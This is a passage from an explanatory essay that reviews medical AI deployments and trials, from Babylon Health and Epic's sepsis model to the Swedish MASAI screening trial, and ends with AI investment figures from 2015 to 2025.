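Ali Parsa, a former banker, founded Babylon in London in 2013. Its app offered video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and suggested what to do. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the version of the chatbot that made the company famous. It relied on a graph that medical experts drew up to link diseases to symptoms and risk factors. Babylon took the frequency of each disease from medical statistics where possible, and doctors estimated how often each disease caused each symptom.

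The program combined these numbers using the ordinary rules of probability, so its answers depended heavily on the doctors' estimates. Suppose that out of 1,000 people with a cough, 200 have a cold and 20 have flu, and that doctors estimate that 10% of colds and 90% of flu cases cause a fever. Then 20 people with colds and 18 with flu have a fever, so if a user reports one, the chance that they have flu rather than a cold rises from 9% to 47%. If the doctors had put the figure for colds at 20%, 40 people with colds would have a fever, and the chance of flu would be only 31%.

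The chatbot chose the questions that would do most to confirm or rule out a disease. It then weighed how likely each disease was and how much harm it might do under each of six courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. A small chance of a heart attack could therefore outweigh a large chance of indigestion. For some dangerous combinations of symptoms, fixed rules overrode the calculation.

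Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who worked at Babylon from late 2016 to late 2017, told MedCity News (*Babylon Health's CEO 'Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes'*) that the app ran on "decision trees within spreadsheets" when he arrived, but that the company was quickly starting to build the graph. His account is the source of critics' common claim that Babylon's AI was just a spreadsheet. That description fits the app of 2016 but not the system Babylon tested in 2018. His other complaint, that doctors were still typing in the probabilities, matches the company's own paper.

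### The exam claim

In June 2018 Parsa announced at the Royal College of Physicians in London that the chatbot had scored 81% on the exam British doctors take to become general practitioners (GPs), compared with an average of 72% for human doctors.

Razzaki and colleagues tested Babylon's system on practice diagnosis questions for two parts of the exam, and counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among its first three suggestions. The system got 13 of 15 right for one part and 27 of 36 for the other. Those two percentages average 81%, but the system got 78% of all the questions right (40 of 51). Razzaki and colleagues give 72% as the average pass mark, which is the score a candidate needs, not the score doctors usually get. They also state that the result doesn't show the system could pass the whole exam.

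The main experiment in the paper was more careful. Doctors played patients from 100 written cases and consulted both the chatbot and seven other doctors, who each saw between 47 and 78 of the cases.

| Measure | Babylon | Doctors' average | Range among doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the list of possible conditions included the right one | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1–93.8% |
| Share of the listed conditions that were right | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9–56.5% |
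| Advice that was safe | 97.0% | 93.1% | 88.2–100% |
| Advice that was neither unsafe nor too cautious | 90.0% | 90.5% | 85.7–94.1% |

Six of the seven doctors found the right condition more often than Babylon's chatbot did, although the chatbot looks about as good as the doctors on these figures. The seventh doctor found it in only 64.1% of cases, which pulled the doctors' average down. An independent doctor rated 83% of Babylon's lists acceptable, but one of Babylon's own GPs accepted only 52% of them. The same GP accepted at least 76.9% of the lists from each human doctor.

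The set-up also differed from ordinary use. In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in The Lancet, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) objected that doctors had entered the symptoms. A frightened patient may leave out details that a doctor would know matter. Every case also involved a condition that the system already covered. The critics concluded that Babylon had no convincing evidence that its system could beat doctors in realistic conditions, and that the system might do much worse.

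Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied in Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018) that the company had never meant to claim that its system could outperform doctors in natural settings. Babylon's paper makes no such claim and calls for larger studies with real patients, but Parsa's speech had given the opposite impression.

David Watkins, a cancer doctor, tested the app himself and posted dozens of recordings from 2017 to 2020, including some in which the chatbot reassured users who described the symptoms of a heart attack. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* describes another example he published, in which the chatbot suggested only depression or a panic attack to a 59-year-old woman who smoked and had sudden chest pain, but told a man with the same details that he might have a serious heart problem. A model based on probabilities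 may reasonably give men and women different answers, but this one was also supposed to take account of harm and should have warned them both. Recordings chosen by a critic can't show how often such mistakes happened, and Babylon had no trial with real patients that could.

### A fixed fee for each patient

Babylon opened an NHS practice called GP at Hand in London in 2017. *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence* (Kampmann, 2024), a case study based on 81 interviews, reports that the practice had grown to more than 96,000 patients by December 2020. The NHS pays a GP practice a fixed yearly fee for each patient, however often the patient sees a doctor. Published figures for the fee range from £100 to £180, depending on the source and the year.

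A practice paid a fixed fee makes money if its patients need few appointments. Babylon attracted mostly young and healthy people, who should have been cheap to treat, but they asked for more appointments than expected because the app made booking easy. The chatbot was supposed to handle this demand, but only about half of the patients used it. Parsa admitted in 2022 that the company lost money on every patient it had in Britain.

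Payments to GP at Hand also contributed to a £22 million budget shortfall in the London borough where it was registered, while other practices were left with the sicker patients, according to Powell (2026) in *Deceptive Stories About Scale*. Babylon's agreement with a hospital trust in Wolverhampton was meant to serve a city of 300,000 people, but only 5,000 signed up and the contract ended eight years early, according to LSE.

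### The American contracts

Babylon then turned to the United States, where it signed a riskier kind of contract. A health insurer paid it a fixed monthly sum for each member. If the members' medical bills, including those for care in hospitals Babylon did not run, came to less than these payments, Babylon kept some or all of the difference, but if they came to more, it had to cover some or all of the excess. By the end of 2022 it had 261,000 American members on these terms, 79% of them on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes.

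The company's annual filing, Babylon's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2023), shows how little the contracts left over.

| Millions of dollars | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments under these contracts | 26.0 | 218.8 | 1,026.3 |
| Medical bills | 25.1 | 219.6 | 1,017.0 |
| Left over | 0.9 | −0.9 | 9.2 |
| Operating loss of the whole company | 201.0 | 312.7 | 369.8 |

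Revenue under the contracts grew almost fortyfold in two years, but nearly all of it went to medical bills. The $9.2 million left in 2022 would have covered about two weeks of the company's sales and administrative costs.

Babylon had expected its technology to keep members healthier and out of hospital. Rajib Ghosh, a health-care consultant, suggests in INFORMS's *The Fall of Babylon* (2023) that Babylon's models did not account for problems common among people on Medicaid, such as addiction, unstable housing and lack of transport. Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023), which draws on interviews with nine former senior employees, reports that many patients in Missouri had no smartphone, or one too basic to run the app. Babylon had to build a web version and send staff door to door to sign people up.

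### The collapse

Babylon joined the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 by merging with a company that existed only to take another business public. Investors in such a company can ask for their money back before the merger, and most did. Babylon had hoped to raise $575 million but got about $229 million. The following year, interest rates rose and investors became much less willing to fund start-ups that lost money. A year after the listing, the shares had fallen to 37 cents.

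One of Babylon's lenders, AlbaCore Capital, took the company private in 2023, and a rescue merger then fell through. In August most of the business became insolvent. eMed, an American digital-health company, bought GP at Hand and related British assets for £500,000, and the practice kept seeing patients. In the United States, Babylon handed responsibility for its members back to their insurers. By October its administrators had raised less than $7 million by selling parts of the company. Parsa has since started another AI company, Quadrivia. Its assistant for doctors, Qu, features in Telecare Aware's *The 10 point pattern of failure of healthcare tech companies*.

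### If the models had been perfect

| Part | Problem | Would a perfect model have solved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Watson for Oncology and Babylon's chatbot gave unsafe advice | Yes |
| Data | Watson for Oncology learned one hospital's preferences | Only if it had learned which treatments work |
| Hospital workflow | MD Anderson's system could not read the new records | No |
| Business model | IBM neglected the products it had bought | No |
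| Business model | Babylon's patients wanted more appointments than the NHS fee covered | Partly |
| Business model | Babylon had to pay its American members' medical bills | Partly |

Watson for Oncology is the clearest case of AI that wasn't good enough. Hospitals would have tolerated awkward software if it reliably chose the treatment most likely to keep a patient alive. But even a model that perfectly imitated the doctors in New York would have been of little use to hospitals that already had good specialists. The rest of Watson Health would probably have lost customers however capable Watson was, because those customers were complaining about neglected products.

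Babylon would probably have failed even with a perfect symptom checker. To break even in 2022, it would have had to cut its members' medical bills by 36%, or by 30% excluding a write-down of assets. Under any contract that let the insurer keep part of the savings, it would have needed a larger cut. A perfect checker could have prevented some unnecessary visits and caught some illnesses early, but members would still have needed operations, insulin and maternity care. With more members to share its overheads, Babylon could have broken even with a smaller cut, but it needed investors to pay for that growth, and by then they had stopped funding it.

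A perfect symptom checker might have helped more in Britain, because many appointments there are for minor complaints. But it could not have helped with patients who ignored it, or who needed a doctor to examine them or write a prescription.

### How much of it was deep learning?

IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, a year before deep learning took off, and used much simpler statistics to combine its scores. Watson for Oncology was trained on at most a few hundred invented patients for each cancer, far fewer than deep learning normally needs. IBM put the Watson name on so many products that some may have used deep learning, but Watson's best-known failures did not depend on it.

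Babylon used deep learning in a supporting role. One network helped to interpret what users typed. *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models* (2018) describes another, which estimated the probability of every condition in a single step because exact calculations on such a large graph were too slow. This network learned from simulated cases generated by the graph, so it could give the graph's answers faster but could not correct them.

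Babylon's researchers later found a better way to reason with such models. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, ranked diseases by how well each would explain the symptoms as their cause, rather than by how strongly it was associated with them. This raised the program's rank on written cases from the top 48% of 44 doctors to the top 25%. The method was promising, but it did not use deep learning, and its test shared the 2018 test's weakness of relying on written cases.

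Both companies' failures therefore provide little evidence about what deep learning can do in medicine, and even less about large language models, which don't need doctors to type in probabilities. But incompatible patient-record software would hinder a better model too, and a company that agreed to pay its members' hospital bills could lose money on them whatever method it used.

### Selling before testing

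Some critics say more generally that AI companies sell products before knowing whether they work. There is good evidence that IBM and Babylon both did. IBM was promoting Watson for Oncology around the world while its own specialists were collecting examples of bad advice, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. Harvey says Babylon's sales staff promised customers features that nobody had built. Two former employees told Sifted that a video Parsa showed at the 2018 event was a mock-up by a marketing firm, although he had told the audience that "none of this is a show". When Undark asked about testing, Babylon's clinical innovation director said the company had taken important steps, but not yet "in the form of clinical trials".

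This criticism would still apply under the perfect-model test, because neither company had done the studies needed to show that its models were perfect. A hospital would have had to buy on trust. The criticism also applies to any kind of AI, including deep learning. Konam recalls that companies pitching to a hospital group in Pittsburgh often claimed 99.9% accuracy, and that their products nearly always fell far short when the group tried them on its own data. He had a competing company to promote, but his account suggests that unsupported accuracy claims were common well beyond IBM and Babylon.

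It is less clear that selling AI products before testing them could cause an AI winter. Two well-known failures can't show how common the practice is. Buyers can also protect themselves, as the hospital group in Pittsburgh did, and this is easier in most industries than in medicine. A company can try translation software in an afternoon and stop paying if the results are poor, but a hospital may need years to learn whether a cancer program has helped its patients, and until then it has little to rely on except the seller's claims. Selling before testing is therefore more likely to damage trust in medical AI than in AI generally.

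## Studies of medical AI in use

IBM and Babylon never ran the studies that could have shown whether their products helped patients. Other researchers tested medical AI in working hospitals and clinics, and their best-known results from 2020 to 2022 were poor. These results are better evidence about AI than a company's collapse, because the researchers examined the models rather than the business around them. Randomised trials came later and have had better results, though not all found a benefit.

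### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

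In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. An external validation tests a model on patients from outside the places where the developer built it. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure that gives the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

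Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis patients from hospital bills and dated onset from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had already spotted the problem, which doesn't help those doctors. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after treatment had begun. Epic disputed the results, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

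The sepsis model also performed poorly at some sites outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, so the model did well in some places and worse than guessing in at least one. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model's alerts were little better than random in two county emergency departments.

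### Why most of the alarms were false

For every 1,000 hospital stays, the Michigan figures work out like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false, so staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

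Most of the model's alerts were false, partly because the model was weak and partly because few patients had sepsis. The model raised an alert for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, so an alert did carry some information. But patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to 1, so they accounted for far more of the alerts. If half the patients on a ward had sepsis, the same model would produce 165 true alerts and 85 false ones per 1,000 patients. If only 1% had sepsis, it would produce about 3 true alerts and 169 false ones.

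Even correct alerts were often unnecessary, because doctors had started treatment without the model's help. Only 183 of the patients it caught, or about 5 per 1,000 stays, had not received antibiotics in good time. Hospital staff therefore had to deal with 181 alerts to reach 5 patients whom an alert might have helped them treat sooner. That might be worthwhile if each alert took seconds to check, but nurses and doctors who see mostly false alarms learn to ignore the alerts.

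### When the patients change

A model can also get worse without anyone altering it. COVID-19 filled hospitals with patients unlike those on whom Epic had built its model, a severe case of distribution shift. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first local case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

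Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers didn't measure the alerts' accuracy. But even a correct alert could mislead, because hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis and many of these patients had a virus.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed the earlier complaints about method and let each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version did better at every site and alarm setting.

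Most alerts were still false. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUC of the four sites (0.92), but only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, and 20% of its alerts were right. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC (0.85), but 6.4% of its patients had sepsis, and 26% of its alerts were right.

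The sites also needed very different alert thresholds. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37 to catch the same share, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. True alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which is early enough to affect treatment. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether more patients survived, and they left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet.

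Neither version uses deep learning. The original adds up weighted risk factors, a statistical method much older than the AI boom, and the second combines many small decision trees. The most famous bad result in medical AI is therefore evidence of careless definitions and missing tests, but it provides hardly any evidence about deep learning, the technology that excited investors.

### The COVID-19 models

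The pandemic also set off a rush to build models meant to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and scans or to predict which patients would become seriously ill. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts et al., 2021) reports a search for every such imaging study from the first nine months of 2020. Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening, and reviewed in detail the 62 that documented their methods well enough. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

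The reasons included small and biased sets of images, and too little contact between developers and the doctors who would use their programs. In one common mistake, several teams took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a public collection of young children with pneumonia. A model trained on these images can separate the two sets almost perfectly by telling children from adults, even if it cannot detect COVID-19. Its accuracy would fall sharply in a hospital where every patient was an adult, and external validation would have revealed this at once.

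A larger review tracked the problem for two years. In its first months, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) examined 66 models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* and recommended none. They rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study, or gaps in its description, made the reported accuracy hard to trust. The final version, in 2022, covered 606 models, or tests of models, that predicted how ill people would become. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The typical new model was based on the records of 414 people, 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. The developers of 69% of the new models didn't publish the underlying equation.

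In the few studies at low risk of bias, models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 when their developers tested them and between 0.56 and 0.78 in external validations, on a scale equivalent to the AUC. The two ranges don't compare the same models, so part of the difference may come from which models people chose to test again. Still, they suggest that a developer's own figure is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

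This record is damning but narrow. Researchers were working in an emergency with whatever data they could get, and no business depended on most of the models. Many weren't AI in any modern sense, since the review covered simple scoring systems as well as deep learning. A few models worked, including QCovid, which estimated the risk to people in the general population.

### Eye screening in Thailand

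Google's eye-screening program was a fairer test of deep learning. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. Google's program could grade a photograph immediately, and it had done very well on stored images.

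For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the program in 11 clinics and interviewed them. Its makers had designed it to reject any photograph too poor to grade safely. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to visit a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. The clinics also had to upload every image, and some had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in two hours.

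The researchers in this study examined how the clinics worked and didn't report how accurately the program graded images, though people often cite the study as proof that the AI failed. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics over roughly the same period. The program caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images. Both cleared about 95% of the patients who had no such disease.

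So the program graded eyes at least as well as specialists while nurses struggled to use it. Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork, writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed each rejected image and the patient's records before anyone had to travel. That was easy compared with fixing the slow internet. The accuracy study had no comparison group and didn't follow patients long enough to show whether fewer went blind.

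### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The newest large trial tested AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, which runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients at these clinics see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. AI Consult uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and comment on the diagnosis and treatment. It comments without being asked, and the officer is free to ignore its advice.

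*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI decision support tool at 16 clinics, where 52 clinical officers had the tool and 51 did not. These officers treated 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by a panel of experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't.

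Those raw percentages make the tool look slightly harmful, but they don't account for how unevenly the two groups were spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, while another contributed 90 to the AI group and 585 to the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%. The uncertainty ranged from a 45% cut to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show a benefit, though it makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

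Experts read 2,000 of the visit notes and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. The AI cost about 4 cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But officers prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often as before, and patients were no more satisfied.

An earlier study at the same clinics had been more encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), who worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits with a nearly identical tool. Reviewers had identified those errors from the records. One possible explanation for the different results is that the software may have prompted officers to write fuller notes, which would make them look more careful on paper whether or not patients got better sooner. Another is that there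 was little room for improvement, since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool and Penda already audited its clinicians regularly. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

The experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in only about a fifth of cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The experts thought that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. If that judgement is fair, officers did not use much of the good advice when treating patients.

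### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI can improve medical care comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer, read with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program first scored each one for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the program marking suspicious areas.

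*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in The Lancet. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment is due. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. The table's figures for interval cancers come directly from the trial, and the others are calculated from its reported accuracy.

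| For every 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | about 15 | about 15 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, while recalling no more healthy women and cutting radiologists' reading work by 44%. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were also lower with AI, at 82 against 93, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study was designed to show only that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that standard, with a range of uncertainty from 35% better to 18% worse.

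Finding more cancers doesn't guarantee that fewer women die. Some small cancers would never have caused harm, and treating them exposes women to surgery or drugs they don't need. The lower number of large and aggressive interval cancers is a hopeful sign, but the trial did not measure deaths. It also included women from only one country, which has well-organised screening.

In the table, more than twice as many healthy women as women with cancer were recalled, with or without AI, because breast cancer is rare among the women who attend screening. Doctors accept this because about 2% of women are recalled, each for one further examination. By contrast, Epic's first sepsis model interrupted the care of 18% of patients and still missed most cases of sepsis.

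### Taking notes

Doctors have adopted AI faster for paperwork than for diagnosis. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type, often in the evening. Mistakes are usually easy to correct because the doctor was in the room and reads the draft before signing it.

In an early survey of 263 clinicians at six American health systems, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe, according to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the study behind that report, had no comparison group and states that participation was voluntary. In a similar project at Emory Healthcare, only 11% of users responded, and the researchers warned that respondents were probably the enthusiasts,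 according to Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025).

The randomised results are more modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's scribe, one from the company Nabla, or no scribe. Over two months, Nabla's users cut the time they spent on each note by 9.5% compared with doctors who had no scribe. Microsoft's users cut it by 1.7%, which could be due to chance. Both groups reported slightly less exhaustion and said the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the figures may understate the effect of using one all the time.

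A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, also found less exhaustion among clinicians who had a scribe. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* presents this as a clear success, but Consultant360 adds that the clinicians' professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Neither trial was about patients' health.

### Authorised and widely used

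Doctors and hospitals seem to have kept adopting AI after the failures of Watson for Oncology and Babylon. By the middle of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey of nearly 1,200 doctors, 66% said they used some kind of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tried AI scribes with 18 doctors in July 2023 and had more than 800 clinicians using them a year later. By early 2026, many Swedish regions had started to use AI in breast screening.

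These numbers don't measure whether patients are better off, though. Most AI devices reach the American market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which seldom requires a trial. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) pointed out that American and European rules focused on accuracy and did not require a device to improve patients' health. The count also includes products that hardly anyone uses, since it records permission to sell rather than sales.

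Counts of users have the opposite weakness, because a doctor who once translated a leaflet with a chatbot may answer yes to the same survey question as one who relies on AI for every scan. Wide use also doesn't show that a product works well. Hundreds of hospitals ran Epic's original sepsis model before outsiders had checked it properly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had moved to the second.

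### What the early failures came from

The Swedish and Thai programs matched or beat specialists, which suggests that deep learning can cope with real patients. Epic's second sepsis model improved on the first without a new kind of AI. The best argument for a lasting limit is distribution shift, since the second sepsis model still needed adjusting to each hospital and nobody has found a way to make a model immune to changes in its patients. But hospitals can manage that problem by testing models locally and retesting them later, which takes money and effort but doesn't make the models useless. The many false alarms are a different kind of limit, because they result from the rarity of the disease and human screeners face them too.

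Poor testing explains more of the failures, including those of nearly all the COVID-19 models and of a sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals installed based on its maker's figures. It doesn't explain the trouble in Thailand, where Google had tested its program thoroughly on images and sent researchers to watch it in use, or why a carefully designed trial in Kenya found no clear benefit.

The difficulty of fitting a tool into clinical work applies best to the Thai clinics, and it may be part of the reason the Kenyan officers passed over good advice. In 2025 OpenAI called the problem a "model-implementation gap", a diagnosis that favors its commercial interest, since it sells the models. Fitting the tool in better would not have fixed the first sepsis alarm, which flagged the wrong patients. The Swedish trial shows that fitting a tool in can be easy. Kristina Lång, who led it, said that clinics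 in principle only had to connect the software to their existing systems. The program gave its score before a radiologist opened the image, so nobody had to change how they dealt with patients.

On this evidence, most of the early failures came from releasing or publishing models that nobody had tested properly, and the Thai failure came from conditions in the clinics. People can correct both faults, and in sepsis and eye screening they largely did. The Kenyan result is a reason for caution about the next step, because a model can give good advice and still change little if clinicians disregard it or most patients would have recovered anyway.

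### Why medicine adopts AI slowly

Even good medical AI spreads slowly, for reasons that mostly don't apply to a bank or an advertising company. The most visible reason is regulation, since a developer may need permission to sell a program and again to change it substantially. Doctors also reasonably want trials, which take years, and the evidence is nearly always about old AI by the time it is published. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. The Kenyan trial was much quicker, but OpenAI had released several generations of better models by the time its results appeared.

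Liability makes doctors and hospitals even more careful. The doctor generally remains responsible for a decision whatever the software recommends, and can get into trouble for following bad advice or ignoring good advice. This favours tools whose work a doctor can check quickly, which is probably one reason scribes spread so much faster than programs that suggest a diagnosis.

Adoption also depends on who pays. American insurers mostly pay for visits, tests and procedures, so a program that saves a doctor ten minutes brings in no money unless the doctor fits in another patient, and one that prevents an illness can cost the hospital income. In Sweden, the regions that run the screening also pay the radiologists, so a 44% cut in reading work saves them money directly. Incentives can also speed the adoption of the wrong tool. American regulators judge hospitals partly on how they handle sepsis,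 which gave hospitals a reason to install a sepsis alarm even without good evidence that it worked.

Fragmented records are a more practical obstacle. A model needs the same facts in the same form wherever it runs, but hospitals record and bill for the same illness differently. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the Thai accuracy study, lists the lack of universal electronic records and of standards for exchanging data among the barriers in Thailand. Epic's sepsis model avoided this problem because it was built into the record system that hospitals already used. It spread quickly for that reason, which suggests that convenience can matter more to hospitals than proof that a model works.

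Health care is therefore a poor place to look for early signs of an AI winter. Slow adoption there may be due to insurers' payment rules or old databases, and AI may still be selling well in other industries. Reports of failures also come late. The sepsis results that alarmed people in 2021 described a statistical model released in 2018 and tested on patients from 2018 and 2019. Raji and colleagues also suggested that AI failures in medicine are unusually visible because medicine routinely tests its products.

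## Investment figures and company surveys

By the funding test, an AI winter should show up as a fall in total funding across the field, which a single bankruptcy or hospital trial cannot show. Funding totals rose during the first years of the warnings, fell in 2022 and 2023, and then rose far above their previous peak. Some began to fall again in 2026.

### Investment since 2015

The fullest investment series is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Its private investment figures, which are exact only from 2017, cover venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The corporate total adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The counts of newly funded companies up to 2024 come from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a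 newsletter from the bank MUFG that reprints them from the previous Stanford review.

| Year | Corporate total, $ billion | Private investment, $ billion | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25.4 | – | 572 |
| 2016 | 33.8 | – | 712 |
| 2017 | 53.7 | 25.7 | 983 |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 43.1 | 1,234 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | 58.2 | 1,198 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | 73.8 | 1,406 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | 1,876 |
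| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | 1,601 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | 1,891 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | 2,049 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 3,499 |

Piekniewski predicted a winter in May 2018, and private investment rose by 35% in 2019. Floridi said in February 2020 that one was on its way, but investment rose by 27% that year and almost doubled in 2021. Investors had not yet acted on the concerns these writers had about the technology.

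Investment came closest to a winter in the two years after 2021. Private investment fell by 28%. Total corporate investment fell by 44%, mostly because companies made fewer acquisitions. But private investment in 2023 was 41% higher than in 2020, and slightly more new companies received funding than in 2021. Private investment passed its 2021 peak in 2024, but American prices had risen by about 16% since 2021, so after inflation it did not fully recover until 2025.

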